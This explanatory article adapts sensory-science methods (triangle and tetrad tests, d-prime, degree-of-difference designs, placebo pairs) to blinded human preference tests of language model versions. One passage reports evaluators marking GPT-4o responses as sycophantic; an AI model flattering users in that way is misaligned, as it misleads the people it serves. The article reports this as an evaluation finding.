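# Blinded human preference tests for language model training gains

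## What does a blinded preference test of a new model measure?

In a blinded preference test, people compare two products without knowing which is which and say which one they prefer. Food companies have tested recipes this way for decades. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do the same by having people read two responses to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and choose between them.

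One reason to run the test is to check a training gain, which is an improvement in a language model's responses that the developer attributes to a change in training. Developers keep making such changes. They add data, alter the reward that steers the model's answers, or simply train for longer. The version before the change is the old model and the version after it is the new model. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) contains a small example, a set of 900 prompts on which people had compared Gemma 1.0 with Gemma 1.1, successive versions of a Google model.

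In a blinded preference test, two models answer the same prompt. A model usually picks its words at random from a set of probabilities, so it would answer the same prompt differently a second time, and the rater sees only one answer from each model. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, the visitor writes the prompt and reads the answers of "Model A" and "Model B" side by side. The visitor then votes that the first is better, the second is better, the two are equal or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). Other organisations recruit their raters. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, reports that more than 2,000 people in the UK and the US had tried three new OpenAI models blind within a day of their release, in nearly 2,900 head-to-head conversations.

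Suppose a developer collects 1,250 judgments, each of which is one rater's answer on one pair of responses. Raters prefer the new model in 530 judgments, prefer the old model in 470, and have no preference in 250. Excluding the 250 with no preference, the new model's preference share is 530 out of 1,000, or 53%. Its preference margin, which is how far that share is from 50%, is 3 percentage points. Of all 1,250 judgments, 42.4% favor the new model, 37.6% favor the old one, and 20% favor neither. We use these invented numbers throughout.

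### Fitting the method to the question

Sensory science studies how people perceive food, drink and other consumer goods. According to *Overview of Sensory Evaluation* (Lawless, 2013), its "central dogma" is that the test method must match its objective, and the field uses different methods for different questions.

A discrimination test shows whether people can perceive a difference between products, regardless of which they prefer. In the triangle test, a taster gets three randomly coded samples, two of them the same product, and must pick the odd one out. Someone who tastes no difference will still be right one time in three on average, so the tester looks for a success rate above that. A descriptive panel finds out how products differ. Its members, usually 8 to 12 people, train together until they use words like "astringent" in the same way and can score each product's attributes consistently.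 For a preference test, the company recruits regular users of that kind of product, typically a hundred or more, and they choose the one they like better. *So you want to run a sensory test*, Virginia Tech's guide for wine and cider makers, distinguishes the three kinds of test by the question each one answers: is there a difference, what kind, and how do people feel about it?

Lawless strictly separates the panels. Researchers don't ask trained panelists, who work as measuring instruments, whether they like the product, or ask ordinary consumers to rate its astringency.

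Under this scheme, comparing the old and new models is a preference test, and the 530 to 470 result measures which responses raters liked more. It doesn't show whether they found the new responses more accurate, better organised or just friendlier. An even split would not prove the two models indistinguishable, since raters can see a large difference and disagree about whether it is an improvement. Virginia Tech reminds winemakers that a measurable chemical change often makes no difference that a drinker would notice, and a change in training can likewise move a technical score without changing anything a reader would notice. A separate discrimination test, with its own measure of perceptual distance called d-prime, tests whether people can tell the two models' responses apart.

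### From handwriting samples to model rankings

Measuring quality by comparing pairs is older than the food laboratories. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone noted that an observer given the same pair twice does not always give the same answer. He assumed that each object produces an impression that fluctuates around a usual value. The closer two objects are in quality, the more often these fluctuations reverse their order. The proportion of times that one object wins therefore gives the distance between them, even when quality can't be measured directly. Thurstone had in mind lifted weights and shades of grey, but also the quality of handwriting and children's drawings, which is much closer to judging prose.

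In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula. Each item has a strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is

strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j).

Bradley (1982) acknowledges in *Paired Comparisons* that Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess players in 1929. Bradley's interest came from sensory testing, and one of the first data sets concerned roast pork from pigs fed different diets. He reports that this model and Thurstone's give very similar results in practice.

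*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the formula to language models, ranking more than 50 of them when the site had gathered about 240,000 votes. The site, now named Arena, still ranks models this way and, according to its *FAQ*, counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous. A ranking needs the formula because most models have been compared with only some of the others. With just an old and a new model, the formula adds no information to the preference share. If one model wins 530 comparisons and the other wins 470, the ratio of their strengths is simply 530 to 470, or about 1.13 to 1.

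### The quantity behind the percentage

Take a rater at random from some population and a prompt at random from some collection. Let each model produce one response, and show the pair in some fixed way. Write W for the probability that the rater prefers the new model's response, and L for the probability that the rater prefers the old one's. The test estimates

preference share = W / (W + L).

In the example, the estimates are 0.424 for W and 0.376 for L, which gives 0.53. *Judging with Confidence* defines a win rate in nearly the same way, as an average over prompts and the responses each model might produce. The raters and the way they are shown the responses also belong in the definition, because a preference share measured with different raters, prompts or presentation is a different quantity.

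The pork data show how much results can depend on the raters. Two judges each compared three diets, five times per pair, so each judge assessed each diet ten times. The diets won 1, 7 and 7 times with one judge, and 7, 5 and 3 times with the other. The combined totals of 8, 12 and 10 wins out of 20 make the diets look much alike, although the first judge plainly disliked the pork that the second liked best. Age has a similar but milder effect on judgments of language models. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that in the HUMAINE data, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Participants aged 55 and over also declared more ties than those under 35 (12.5% against 9.7%). For food tests, Bradley's *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*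 (1953) concluded that a consumer panel must represent the market of interest. Chatbot Arena's users are somewhat unrepresentative of the general public, since Chiang and colleagues expect them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

The choice of prompts can matter even more. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python and 53.3% on film recommendations. The judge was another language model and 30 prompts is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The wording of prompts also affects the results. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which also used models as judges, rewriting coding problems to suit different kinds of user shifted the win rates between the same models.

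When the margin is small, the mix of prompts can change which model wins. Suppose the new model has a share of 62% on coding prompts and 47% on everything else, with ties equally common in both. If 40% of the prompts concern coding, its overall share is 53%. If only 10% do, its share is 48.5%, and the old model wins.

Language mixes the two influences, because people who write in Polish and people who write in English differ in more than their prompts. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found pairs of models whose ranking reversed between languages. For example, Mistral Medium beat Llama 4 Maverick on English prompts but lost to it on Chinese, Polish and Russian ones. Those three reversals are based on 19, 30 and 14 comparisons, and the pair comes from a list of the most extreme cases, so some of the effect is probably noise.

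The way responses are shown to raters includes the order of the pair, the buttons, the time allowed and the instructions. Lawless notes that tasters may favour whichever sample comes first. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) examines how preferences vary when the same words are presented in another modality, such as speech. Instructions and raters often change together. Chiang and colleagues gave a sample of Chatbot Arena's comparisons to graduate students, who judged them blind and checked facts with a search engine. The site's users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small Llama model in 81.2% of cases, while the two students whose results are reported preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. Part of that gap may come from who the students were and part from the search engine, but the design cannot separate the two.

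The new model's share of preferences is also relative. Campbell and Sims (2021) point out in *Small-to-Medium-Scale Sensory Evaluation of Horticultural Crops* that a preference test compares the products only with each other, so a new model can win 53% of the preferences even when both answers are bad. But comparisons can stay fairly steady while people's standards change. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

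### Chance, significance and power

The 1,000 stated preferences are a sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different share. The usual analysis starts from the null hypothesis that the true share is exactly one half. Lawless insists that such a null hypothesis is a mathematical equality, not the statement that "there is no difference". He is right, as the pork example shows, because strong and opposite tastes can also produce a share of one half.

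Next comes the question of how often chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the answer is 5% or less. For a paired preference test the rule amounts to

(share − 0.5) / (0.5 / √N) ≥ 1.96,

where N is the number of stated preferences. In the example the left side is 0.03 / 0.0158, or about 1.90, which falls just short. The table that Campbell and Sims reprint for growers puts the requirement at 532 preferences out of 1,000, and the new model has 530. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 6% of the time. That figure is easy to misread: it is not a 6% probability that the models are equally good, because the calculation assumes an even split from the start.

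A confidence interval gives more information than the verdict. It is a range around the observed share, calculated so that the range would include the true share in 95% of repeated tests. Here it runs from 49.9% to 56.1%. Nearly all of the range is above 50%, which favours the new model, but it also includes an even split. Both calculations assume that the judgments are independent.

Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size, and it rises with the number of judgments. Without adequate power, a non-significant result means little. According to Lawless, such a result may mean that the test was sloppy, that there were too few judges, or that the products do not differ.

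### What a critic could say about the 53%

A developer who announced a training gain on the strength of the example would have to answer a number of objections.

- The result may be luck. It misses the conventional threshold, if only by two preferences.
- The 1,250 judgments may come from 50 people who gave 25 each, or from a few dozen prompts used over and over, and then they are not 1,250 independent pieces of evidence.
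- Some raters may have seen no difference and picked a side anyway. If so, an unknown part of the 1,000 stated preferences is guesswork, and the 250 ties understate how often there was nothing to prefer.
- The new model's responses may have stood on the left more often.
- Raters may have recognised the new model by its style, in which case the test was blind in name only.
- The raters may have been the wrong people, unable to spot a factual error in a confident answer, or too unlike the model's actual users.
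- Something besides the training may have changed, such as the hidden instructions that the developer gives the model or the permitted length of a response.
- A second training run with the same change might have produced a model that raters liked less.
- Raters may have liked the new responses at a glance and would tire of them after a week's work.
- Even if the true share is exactly 53%, a margin of 3 points may be too small for anyone to care about.

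## Should raters first be asked whether they can tell the models apart?

If none of the raters could tell the two models' responses apart, the split of 530 to 470 would come from guessing. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985), a working paper on consumer product tests, warns that people who can't tell two products apart choose by chance, and that their choices bias the result. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes how a near-even split can also appear when most people taste no difference between two recipes. A manufacturer who sees 45% of tasters prefer the second recipe could therefore wrongly conclude that the market has two segments and sell both.

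A preference share of 53% is just as ambiguous. Every rater might have noticed a difference, with 53% preferring the new responses and 47% the old. Or only 6% might have noticed a difference and all preferred the new responses, while the other 94% guessed and split evenly. In the first case, nearly half of the users will like the new model less, while in the second, hardly anyone will notice the change. A discrimination test could separate the two cases, so it seems natural to run one first.

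### The main discrimination tests

Sensory scientists mostly choose among five procedures.

- Triangle test: the taster picks the odd one out of three samples. A guess is right one time in three.
- Duo-trio test: the taster gets a reference sample and then two coded samples, and says which of the two matches the reference. A guess is right half the time.
- Tetrad test: the taster gets four samples, two of each product, and sorts them into two pairs. There are three ways to do that, so a guess is right one time in three.
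- Two-alternative forced choice, or 2-AFC: the taster gets one sample of each product and a directed question, such as "which is sweeter?" A guess is right half the time.
- Same-different test: the taster gets a pair, which may be one product twice or one of each, and answers "same" or "different". Guessing has no fixed success rate here, because some people say "different" more readily than others.

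The directed question can also be asked with more samples. In 3-AFC, the taster picks the sweetest of three samples. In the specified tetrad, the taster picks the two sweeter samples out of four, which a guesser gets right one time in six.

### D-prime

A score of 60% correct means different things in a triangle test and a duo-trio test, so testers use Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions to convert both to a common scale, d′ (d-prime). It is the distance between the average impressions of the two products, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. Wichchukit and O'Mahony (2010), in *A Transfer of Technology from Engineering*, trace the measure to radar, where engineers needed to express the strength of an aircraft's echo relative to background noise.

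The conversion is simplest for 2-AFC. The taster compares two impressions, one from each product, and names the stronger. Both impressions vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation √2 times as large as either alone. The probability of a correct answer is therefore

P = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With a d′ of 0 the taster is right 50% of the time. A d′ of 1 gives 76%, which Wichchukit and O'Mahony treat as the threshold of perception, and a d′ of 2 gives 92%.

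A preference test has the same form as 2-AFC, except that raters pick the response they like more instead of the sweeter sample. If they prefer one model 53% of the time, d′ is about 0.11. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that a d′ between 0.5 and 1 is a small difference that not everyone will notice consistently, so 0.11 is tiny by that standard. But this d′ measures only the difference in average liking, and the models may differ much more in tone, length or layout.

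### Why the same difference gives different scores

Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, documents a widely used software package for these calculations. In one of his examples, tasters in a 3-AFC test give 10 correct answers out of 15, or 67%, and the estimated d′ is 1.12. In another, tasters in a triangle test are right 47% of the time, and d′ is 1.29. Guessing would be right one time in three in either test, but the triangle tasters do much worse even though their products are further apart.

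Tasters looking for the odd one out do worse because their decision is harder. Suppose the two weaker samples happen to taste 0 and 1.2 on a scale of sweetness, and the stronger one 1.5. A taster looking for the sweetest correctly picks the 1.5. With the same three sensations, a taster looking for the odd one out wrongly picks the 0, because 1.2 and 1.5 are close together.

Bi and Kuesten report d′ and its variance for 100 answers in each test. The success rates below all correspond to a d′ of about 1. The last column is the square root of the variance and shows how precisely 100 answers measure d′.

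| Test | Correct by guessing | Correct when d′ is about 1 | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-AFC | 50% | 76% | 0.19 |
| 3-AFC | 33% | 64% | 0.17 |
| Specified tetrad | 17% | 46% | 0.15 |
| Tetrad | 33% | 49% | 0.18 |
| Duo-trio | 50% | 58% | 0.34 |
| Triangle | 33% | 42% | 0.31 |

A modest triangle result can thus reflect a fair-sized difference. In *Divergence in wine characteristics produced by wild and domesticated strains of Saccharomyces*, 65 people each did six triangle tests on two wines, one fermented with a wine yeast and the other with a laboratory strain. They picked out the odd wine 42% of the time. If they had instead been asked which wine had more of the quality that set the two apart, the model predicts they would have been right about 76% of the time.

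Because the signal is weak, triangle tests need many trials. Christensen calculates that 297 triangles give an 80% chance of detecting a d′ of 0.9. With 300 the chance drops to 77%, because the number of correct answers needed for significance rises in whole steps. The chance stays above 80% from 318 triangles on. By his approximate formula, 2-AFC would need about 26 answers.

The same-different test yields a d′ only after a correction for how readily tasters say "different." Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe each taster as calling two samples different when the gap between them exceeds the length of a mental yardstick, which varies between people and for one person over time. The tester must therefore also serve identical pairs and compare the answers. In an example from Bi and Kuesten, tasters say "different" for 79 of 100 pairs that really differ and for 73 of 100 identical pairs, which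 gives an estimated d′ of about 1 with a standard error of 0.52.

### Does a fourth sample help?

In theory, the tetrad is far better than the triangle. According to the table, 100 tetrads measure d′ about as precisely as 300 triangles, and neither test requires the tester to know how the products differ. The objection to the tetrad is that a fourth sample tires the palate and strains the memory, which adds noise and lowers d′.

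Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, tried both tests on the same products with children, who would be expected to tire easily. The fourth sample reduced the measured difference, but the tetrad was still the more powerful test. A trial with beers that differed only slightly had a similar result. In that trial, d′ was 15% lower in the tetrad than in the triangle, but in theory the tetrad keeps its advantage until the loss reaches about a third. The proportion of correct answers was also higher in the tetrad, though not significantly.

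The directed version, the specified tetrad, had seemed less promising because in theory it has only a slight advantage over 2-AFC, which any extra noise should cancel. Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2013) compared the two on a large scale in *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* and found the tetrad significantly more sensitive. If their figures held for the population, it would outperform even 2-AFC done twice, but they call for more research before anyone relies on that.

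With text, the fourth sample adds reading time. If each response is 400 words, a rater must read 1,600 words to give a single answer. Unlike a taster who has swallowed the first sample, though, a reader can look back at the first response. The instructions may cause more trouble. Castura, King and Phipps (2018), in *How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test*, found that some untrained tasters systematically misunderstood the sorting task, which would make d′ come out slightly too low. They suggest adding a spoken explanation or a demonstration.

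### Telling apart and liking

People can tell coffee from tea every time and still split evenly over which they prefer. Similarly, the two judges of Bradley's pork disagreed about the diets.

Castura, King and Findlay (2015), in *Similarity-to-Ideal and Degree-of-Difference*, measured perceived difference and closeness to an ideal in one session. They gave each of 100 consumers two samples of a standard cracker and two of a cracker with a slightly changed recipe. On the first bite of each sample, the consumers rated how close it came to their ideal cracker, and on the second, how different it was from the first sample served. The difference ratings were slightly but significantly higher when the two crackers had different recipes than when they had the same one. Closeness to the ideal did not differ significantly between the recipes, and a repeat with cookies gave similar results. A test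 with 100 people could easily miss a weak preference, so the study shows that the difference was easier to detect than any preference for one recipe.

A comparison of two chatbots gave a similar result. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, had 490 people hold 850 blind conversations on personal topics with GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5. The evaluators described two distinct characters, one effusive and full of emoji, the other polite and professional. They marked GPT-4o as sycophantic in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. Overall, 48% of the verdicts favored GPT-4o, 43% favored GPT-5, and 9% were ties, which gives GPT-4o a preference share of 52.7%. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight, so Surge AI is wrong to call this a clear preference. The evaluators' comments do make it plausible that many of them saw a difference and disagreed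 about its value.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers by therapists and by language models and then guessed who had written them. Ratings did not differ significantly between participants who guessed correctly and those who guessed incorrectly.

Researchers have also used preferences to measure discrimination. Buchanan and Henderson (1992), in *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability*, compared asking people which of two products they prefer, which one is Brand X, and whether the two are the same or different. They treat each question as having its own biases, which can raise or lower apparent discrimination. Someone with no firm taste will answer the preference question inconsistently despite noticing the difference, and the brand question is hard for anyone who doesn't know the brand.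 An addendum, *A Relatively Unbiased Measure of Discrimination Ability in Product Design*, replaced the earlier measures because their assumptions had understated people's ability to discriminate. In *Measurement of Discrimination Ability in Taste Tests*, repeated paired comparisons revealed the most discrimination and preference rankings the least.

Sometimes, though, asking people which option they prefer reveals more than asking whether they can tell the options apart. *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity as a test* (1992) reports an experiment in which people were given three cups of water, two distilled and one from the tap. They chose the tap water as their favourite more consistently than they picked it as the odd one out. This could not happen if preferences were random whenever people failed to notice a difference. A follow-up, *Preference gives more consistent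 judgments than oddity only if the task can be modelled as forced choice*, found that the advantage vanished when the preference task had the same decision structure as the search for the odd cup. This rules out the idea that liking is a finer sense than discrimination. Choosing a favourite works like 3-AFC, and the same effect explains the gap between 64% and 42% in the table.

Requiring raters to show that they can tell the models apart has a serious drawback. Raters who fail a triangle test may still have real preferences, and a developer who discards their judgments loses evidence.

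### "Same" has to mean the same model

All these tests assume that two samples of one product are alike. ASTM (2008), the standards body, limits its duo-trio method to homogeneous products and advises another method if people can often distinguish two samples of the same product. Language models fall far short of that condition, because the same model can answer a prompt with a list one time and three paragraphs the next.

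A tester could avoid this by showing the same text twice, but raters could then pass the triangle test just by matching first lines, even if both models were the same. To test whether raters can tell the models apart, the two matching responses must be separate answers from the same model.

The harm this variation does depends on how the tester collects the responses. If every triangle contains fresh answers, two from the old model and one from the new, the test remains fair. When the models don't differ, each answer is equally likely to look odd, so raters will be right one time in three. The variation then only makes a real difference harder to detect. But if a hundred raters see the same three answers, and only the new model's answer contains a table, most of them will pick it. The result will be highly significant, but it will reflect that table rather than a general difference between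 the models. Food testers know this problem. In *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, from the European network of sensory institutes ESN, Fiorella Sinesio warns that triangle tests on variable products often give falsely significant results. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* adds that when samples vary for other reasons, the triangle test can't show whether tasters are responding to the change under study.

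There is good evidence that models have recognisable styles. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that software classifiers can tell which model wrote a text, even after another model has paraphrased or translated it, though they do less well when it has been summarised. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) confirmed that public models' outputs can be told apart, then trained models under controlled conditions to trace the causes. In long conversations, one model can also pick up another's style. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that when one model continues a conversation begun by another, detectors attribute its text to the first model. Each model in a test should therefore write its own earlier turns, because otherwise one may pick up the other's style before raters compare them.

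Human readers do less well than software, at least without practice. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish news articles written by people from those written by models. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts labelled transcripts of counselling sessions as human or AI. They labelled 57% of one model's transcripts and 60% of another's as AI, but also 51% of the human therapists', which gives d′ values of only about 0.15 and 0.23. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), by contrast, experts were right 87.6% of the time over some 9,000 examples. So the result of a discrimination test on text depends heavily on the readers and the material. All three studies compared model text with human text, and two successive versions of one model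 are probably harder to tell apart.

### A degree-of-difference test for models

Since 1985, testers have used another method for foods that vary from batch to batch, such as pizza and sausages. Tasters say how different two samples are, and the tester checks whether the new product differs from the old one by more than samples of the old one differ from each other.

Nottingham's *Getting value out of your sensory testing* gives an example with beer. Thirty panellists rated how much coded samples differed from a labelled control, from 0 (no difference) to 9 (a very large difference). Some of the coded samples were the control itself. Although the panellists had been warned of this, they gave the hidden control an average score of 1.90. Beer A scored 2.67 and Beer B 4.37. Subtracting the hidden control's score leaves 0.77 for A and 2.47 for B, and both differences were significant.

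Pecore, Stoer and colleagues (2006), in *Degree of difference testing*, point out that the original method compares the new product with a single batch of the old one, so the result can depend on which batch the tester chooses as the baseline. They instead compare the new product with two batches of the old one, and those two batches with each other. The fullest design in ESN's guidelines uses two batches of each product and compares all six possible pairs.

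That design suits language models well if each response takes the place of a batch. A developer could proceed as follows.

1. Collect prompts that resemble real use, and have both models answer each prompt twice.
2. Form the six possible pairs for each prompt: one with both old answers, one with both new answers, and four with one of each.
3. Show each rater only one pair per prompt, in random order and without names, and explain that some pairs come from a single model.
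4. Ask how different the two answers would be for someone who needed them, from 0 to 9. The wording should steer raters away from counting changed words.
5. Calculate D = (average for mixed pairs) − ½ × (average for old pairs + average for new pairs).

Suppose the old pairs average 4.1, the new pairs 4.3 and the mixed pairs 4.7. Then D is 0.5. If both models gave the same answers with the same frequencies, the three averages would differ only by chance, and D would be about zero. The test needs the new pairs because comparing the mixed pairs with the old pairs alone would make the new model look different even if its answers merely varied more than the old model's.

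D is in scale points, but the ratings can also yield a d′. Bi and Kuesten show this with 250 like and 250 unlike pairs on a six-point scale. Tasters put 68 of the unlike pairs and 15 of the like pairs in the top category, and d′ comes to about 2. For models, such a d′ would count variation between one model's answers as noise, as the developer wants. But the design doesn't account for possible differences between two training runs with the same recipe. Showing that the new model differs from the old one by more than this would require a second run of the old recipe.

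### Whether to spend the money

A discrimination test is most useful when the preference share is close to one half and the developer needs to know why. An even split can mean that raters' tastes differ or that they don't notice the change. Offering users a choice of style might please everyone in the first case but would be pointless in the second. The test also helps a developer who has made a model cheaper to run and hopes that users won't notice. However, failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, so a claim that users can't tell the models apart needs an equivalence test.

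There is little reason to require that raters can tell the models apart before running the preference test. Suppose the models differ only in what produces the small difference in liking, a d′ of 0.11. By Christensen's formula, raters in a triangle test would then pick the odd response 33.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing. Detecting that gap with 80% power would take more than a million trials, while about two thousand stated preferences would be enough to detect the difference in liking. And if the preference share is reliably above one half, with the order of the responses balanced, some raters must have perceived a difference, so the developer needn't pay to ask them separately.

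The first task may also change how people do the second. Wichchukit and O'Mahony describe an experiment in which consumers compared milks after one of two warm-ups. Those who had first thought about liking and freshness were better at telling the milks apart than those who had practised comparing samples with a reference. Nobody knows whether readers of chatbot answers react the same way, but researchers can easily avoid the risk by giving the two tasks to different people, or by asking for the preference first, as Castura and colleagues did with their crackers.

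A directed question is often better. If the developer changed the training to reduce factual errors, raters can answer "which response is more accurate?", and the test has the efficiency of 2-AFC. Variation between answers also matters less, because a table or a joke may make a response stand out but gives a careful rater no reason to call it more accurate. The question only works if raters can judge accuracy, or whatever other quality it asks about. Someone who doesn't know the subject and has no time to look things up will probably choose the more confident answer. The question also doesn't measure whatever else the training changed, so a model that became more accurate and much more tedious would still win.

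## What do raters say when there is nothing to prefer?

In the running example, raters preferred the new model in 42.4% of judgments, neither model in 20% and the old model in 37.6%. Sensory scientists once reported almost the same pattern, 40–20–40, for pairs in which both samples were the same product. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave supposedly identical samples to more than 2,000 consumers. The split was not always 40–20–40, but most people claimed to prefer one of two matching potato crisps. Only about 30% of the Americans said they had no preference, regardless of where that option appeared on the answer sheet, and Korean consumers chose it even less often.

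The test itself encourages such answers, because many people who are asked which of two samples they prefer assume that the samples differ. Psychologists call this kind of cue a demand characteristic. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) measured its effect with crisps, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. Consumers judged pairs of different products and a "placebo" pair of identical samples, and most reported a preference in the placebo pair. Rating each sample separately for liking produced slightly fewer false preferences than asking for a preference directly. A six-point scale produced the fewest, but only because ties are more common when there are fewer scores to choose from.

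How often people choose "no preference" also varies between countries. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, served grapefruit juice to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese, with identical samples in three of the six pairs. The Americans chose "no preference" for 24% of the identical pairs and the Japanese for 9%.

The share of "no preference" answers also depends on the options offered. Jeon and colleagues raised it to as much as 60% by offering two or three versions of "no preference" instead of one. Tests of language models differ in the same way. Arena offers two such options (equal or both bad). *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, used a five-point scale with a single "Tie" in the middle, and *Aya Model* (2024) instructed annotators to use ties "sparingly". A 20% tie rate could therefore be high in one test and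 low in another.

### The identicality norm

The identicality norm is food researchers' term for the proportion of stated preferences expected when samples are identical. It was 76% for American participants in Hasegawa's study and 91% for Japanese participants. Testers use the norm as a baseline for judging the results of real comparisons.

Comparing raters with the wrong norm can lead to the wrong conclusion about them. If raters of chatbot answers behaved like the Americans in Jeon's study, 1,250 judgments of identical products would contain about 375 ties, compared with about 110 if they behaved like the Japanese in Hasegawa's. The example has 250 ties, so its raters look unusually decisive next to the Americans and unusually indecisive next to the Japanese.

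A tester who knows how consumers respond to identical samples can detect disagreement that the preference share hides. Suppose that with identical samples, 35% of consumers prefer each one and 30% report no preference, while two different recipes split 45–10–45. Neither recipe is ahead, but there are far fewer ties than chance and habit would produce, so many consumers must have tasted a difference and disagreed about which recipe was better.

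Some researchers have tried to remove the false preferences instead of measuring them. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes screening out every consumer who states a preference in the placebo pair. This often leaves only 20–35% of the sample, according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics* (Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues, 2014). Xia and colleagues kept 80–90% by using unusual instructions and questions that reversed the usual cues.

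It's also doubtful that the remaining raters are better judges. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2015) gave 100 consumers three versions of the placebo test. Both people who could tell the samples apart and people who couldn't chose "no preference". Even consumers who were consistent within one version contradicted themselves in another. Based on these preliminary results, Lam and colleagues suggest relying on totals, not individuals, when the differences are small.

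Another approach builds the control into the test. The taster gets three samples, two of them identical, and the tester discards the responses of anyone who prefers one of the identical samples to the other. But people tend to be biased against whichever sample differs from the other two. Yoon, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Confirmation of odd sample bias in triadic design preference tests*, found this bias with 256 consumers and orange juices so similar that there should have been almost no real preference. It appeared in every three-sample design they tried.

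Repeating a test can correct for preferences caused by how the samples are presented. In the *Duo-Trio Difference-Preference Test with Two Replications* (2015), 208 consumers tasted fermented milks twice, with a different product as the reference each time. The researchers counted a preference only if it stayed the same when the reference changed, and otherwise recorded no preference. A developer comparing models can avoid the problem more easily by showing only two responses at a time. If raters saw three and two came from the old model, the new model's response could lose just because it stood out.

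### Two kinds of control pair for text

A developer can build a control pair by showing the same text twice or by showing two responses from the same model, but the two methods measure different things.

When a rater sees the same text twice, any stated preference is false. Taste tests that compare crisps from the same batch are a poor guide to how often this will happen, because the crisps differ slightly and the taster has to compare the second with a memory of the first. A reader can see at once that two paragraphs match word for word, so an attentive rater should almost always declare a tie. These pairs therefore mainly catch people who click without reading. A few are enough, and too many would make raters suspect a trick.

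Two separate answers from one model are closer to the food researchers' placebo pair. The answers differ, so a rater can have good reasons for preferring one, but that preference can't be evidence of a training gain because both answers came from the same training. These pairs therefore show how often raters state a preference when the only differences are those between one model's answers, which is the norm that a model comparison needs. It would make no sense to screen out raters who state a preference on these pairs.

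The norm has to come from the same test. Control pairs should use the same prompts, raters, instructions and buttons as the real pairs, and be mixed in with them without the raters being told. Half of the control pairs should come from each model, as in the degree-of-difference test.

No published study appears to have given people either kind of control pair for chatbot answers and reported how often they declared a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) came closest, by secretly entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, on Chatbot Arena twice. Visitors' votes gave one copy a score of 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. On Arena's scale, a 17-point gap predicts that the higher scorer would win about 52.4% of direct comparisons, close to the 53% in the running example. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls the difference notable, but each score had a margin of error of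 about 20 points, so chance easily explains it. The experiment shows how large a lead can arise between identical models, but not how often visitors had no preference.

### Adding 200 control pairs to the example

Suppose the developer adds 200 same-model pairs and raters state a preference in 152 of them, or 76%. They stated a preference in 80% of the real pairs, so they would probably have stated most of those 1,000 preferences without any change in training.

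Raters expressed a preference in 80% of judgments, compared with 76% in the control. A chi-squared test that treats the control result as exact can overstate the evidence that the models differ. Under that assumption, if nothing had changed, 1,250 judgments should split 475–300–475, with ties in the middle. The actual counts were 530–250–470, and the test gives a probability of about 0.0006 for a discrepancy that large.

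The calculation is wrong because 24% is an estimate from only 200 pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 30%, which includes the 20% of the real test. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) identified this fault in a test proposed by Ennis and Ennis in 2012. Unless the norm comes from a very large sample, that test too often reports differences that don't exist. In the example, comparing tie rates as if 24% were exact would raise a false alarm in nearly half of all experiments, instead of the intended 5%.

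The sound approach is to compare the two sets of counts as two samples, each with its own uncertainty. If the 152 preferences in the control pairs split evenly, the same chi-squared test gives a probability of 0.34 instead of 0.0006. Christensen and colleagues identified two tests of this kind that behave well at ordinary sample sizes. One of them can be broken into parts, so the tie rate and the direction of preference can be examined separately. The tie rates, 20% and 24%, don't differ significantly. The direction of the stated preferences, 530 to 470, can be tested without a norm, because two answers from one model must split evenly in the long run if the developer labels them at random. It remains just short of significance.

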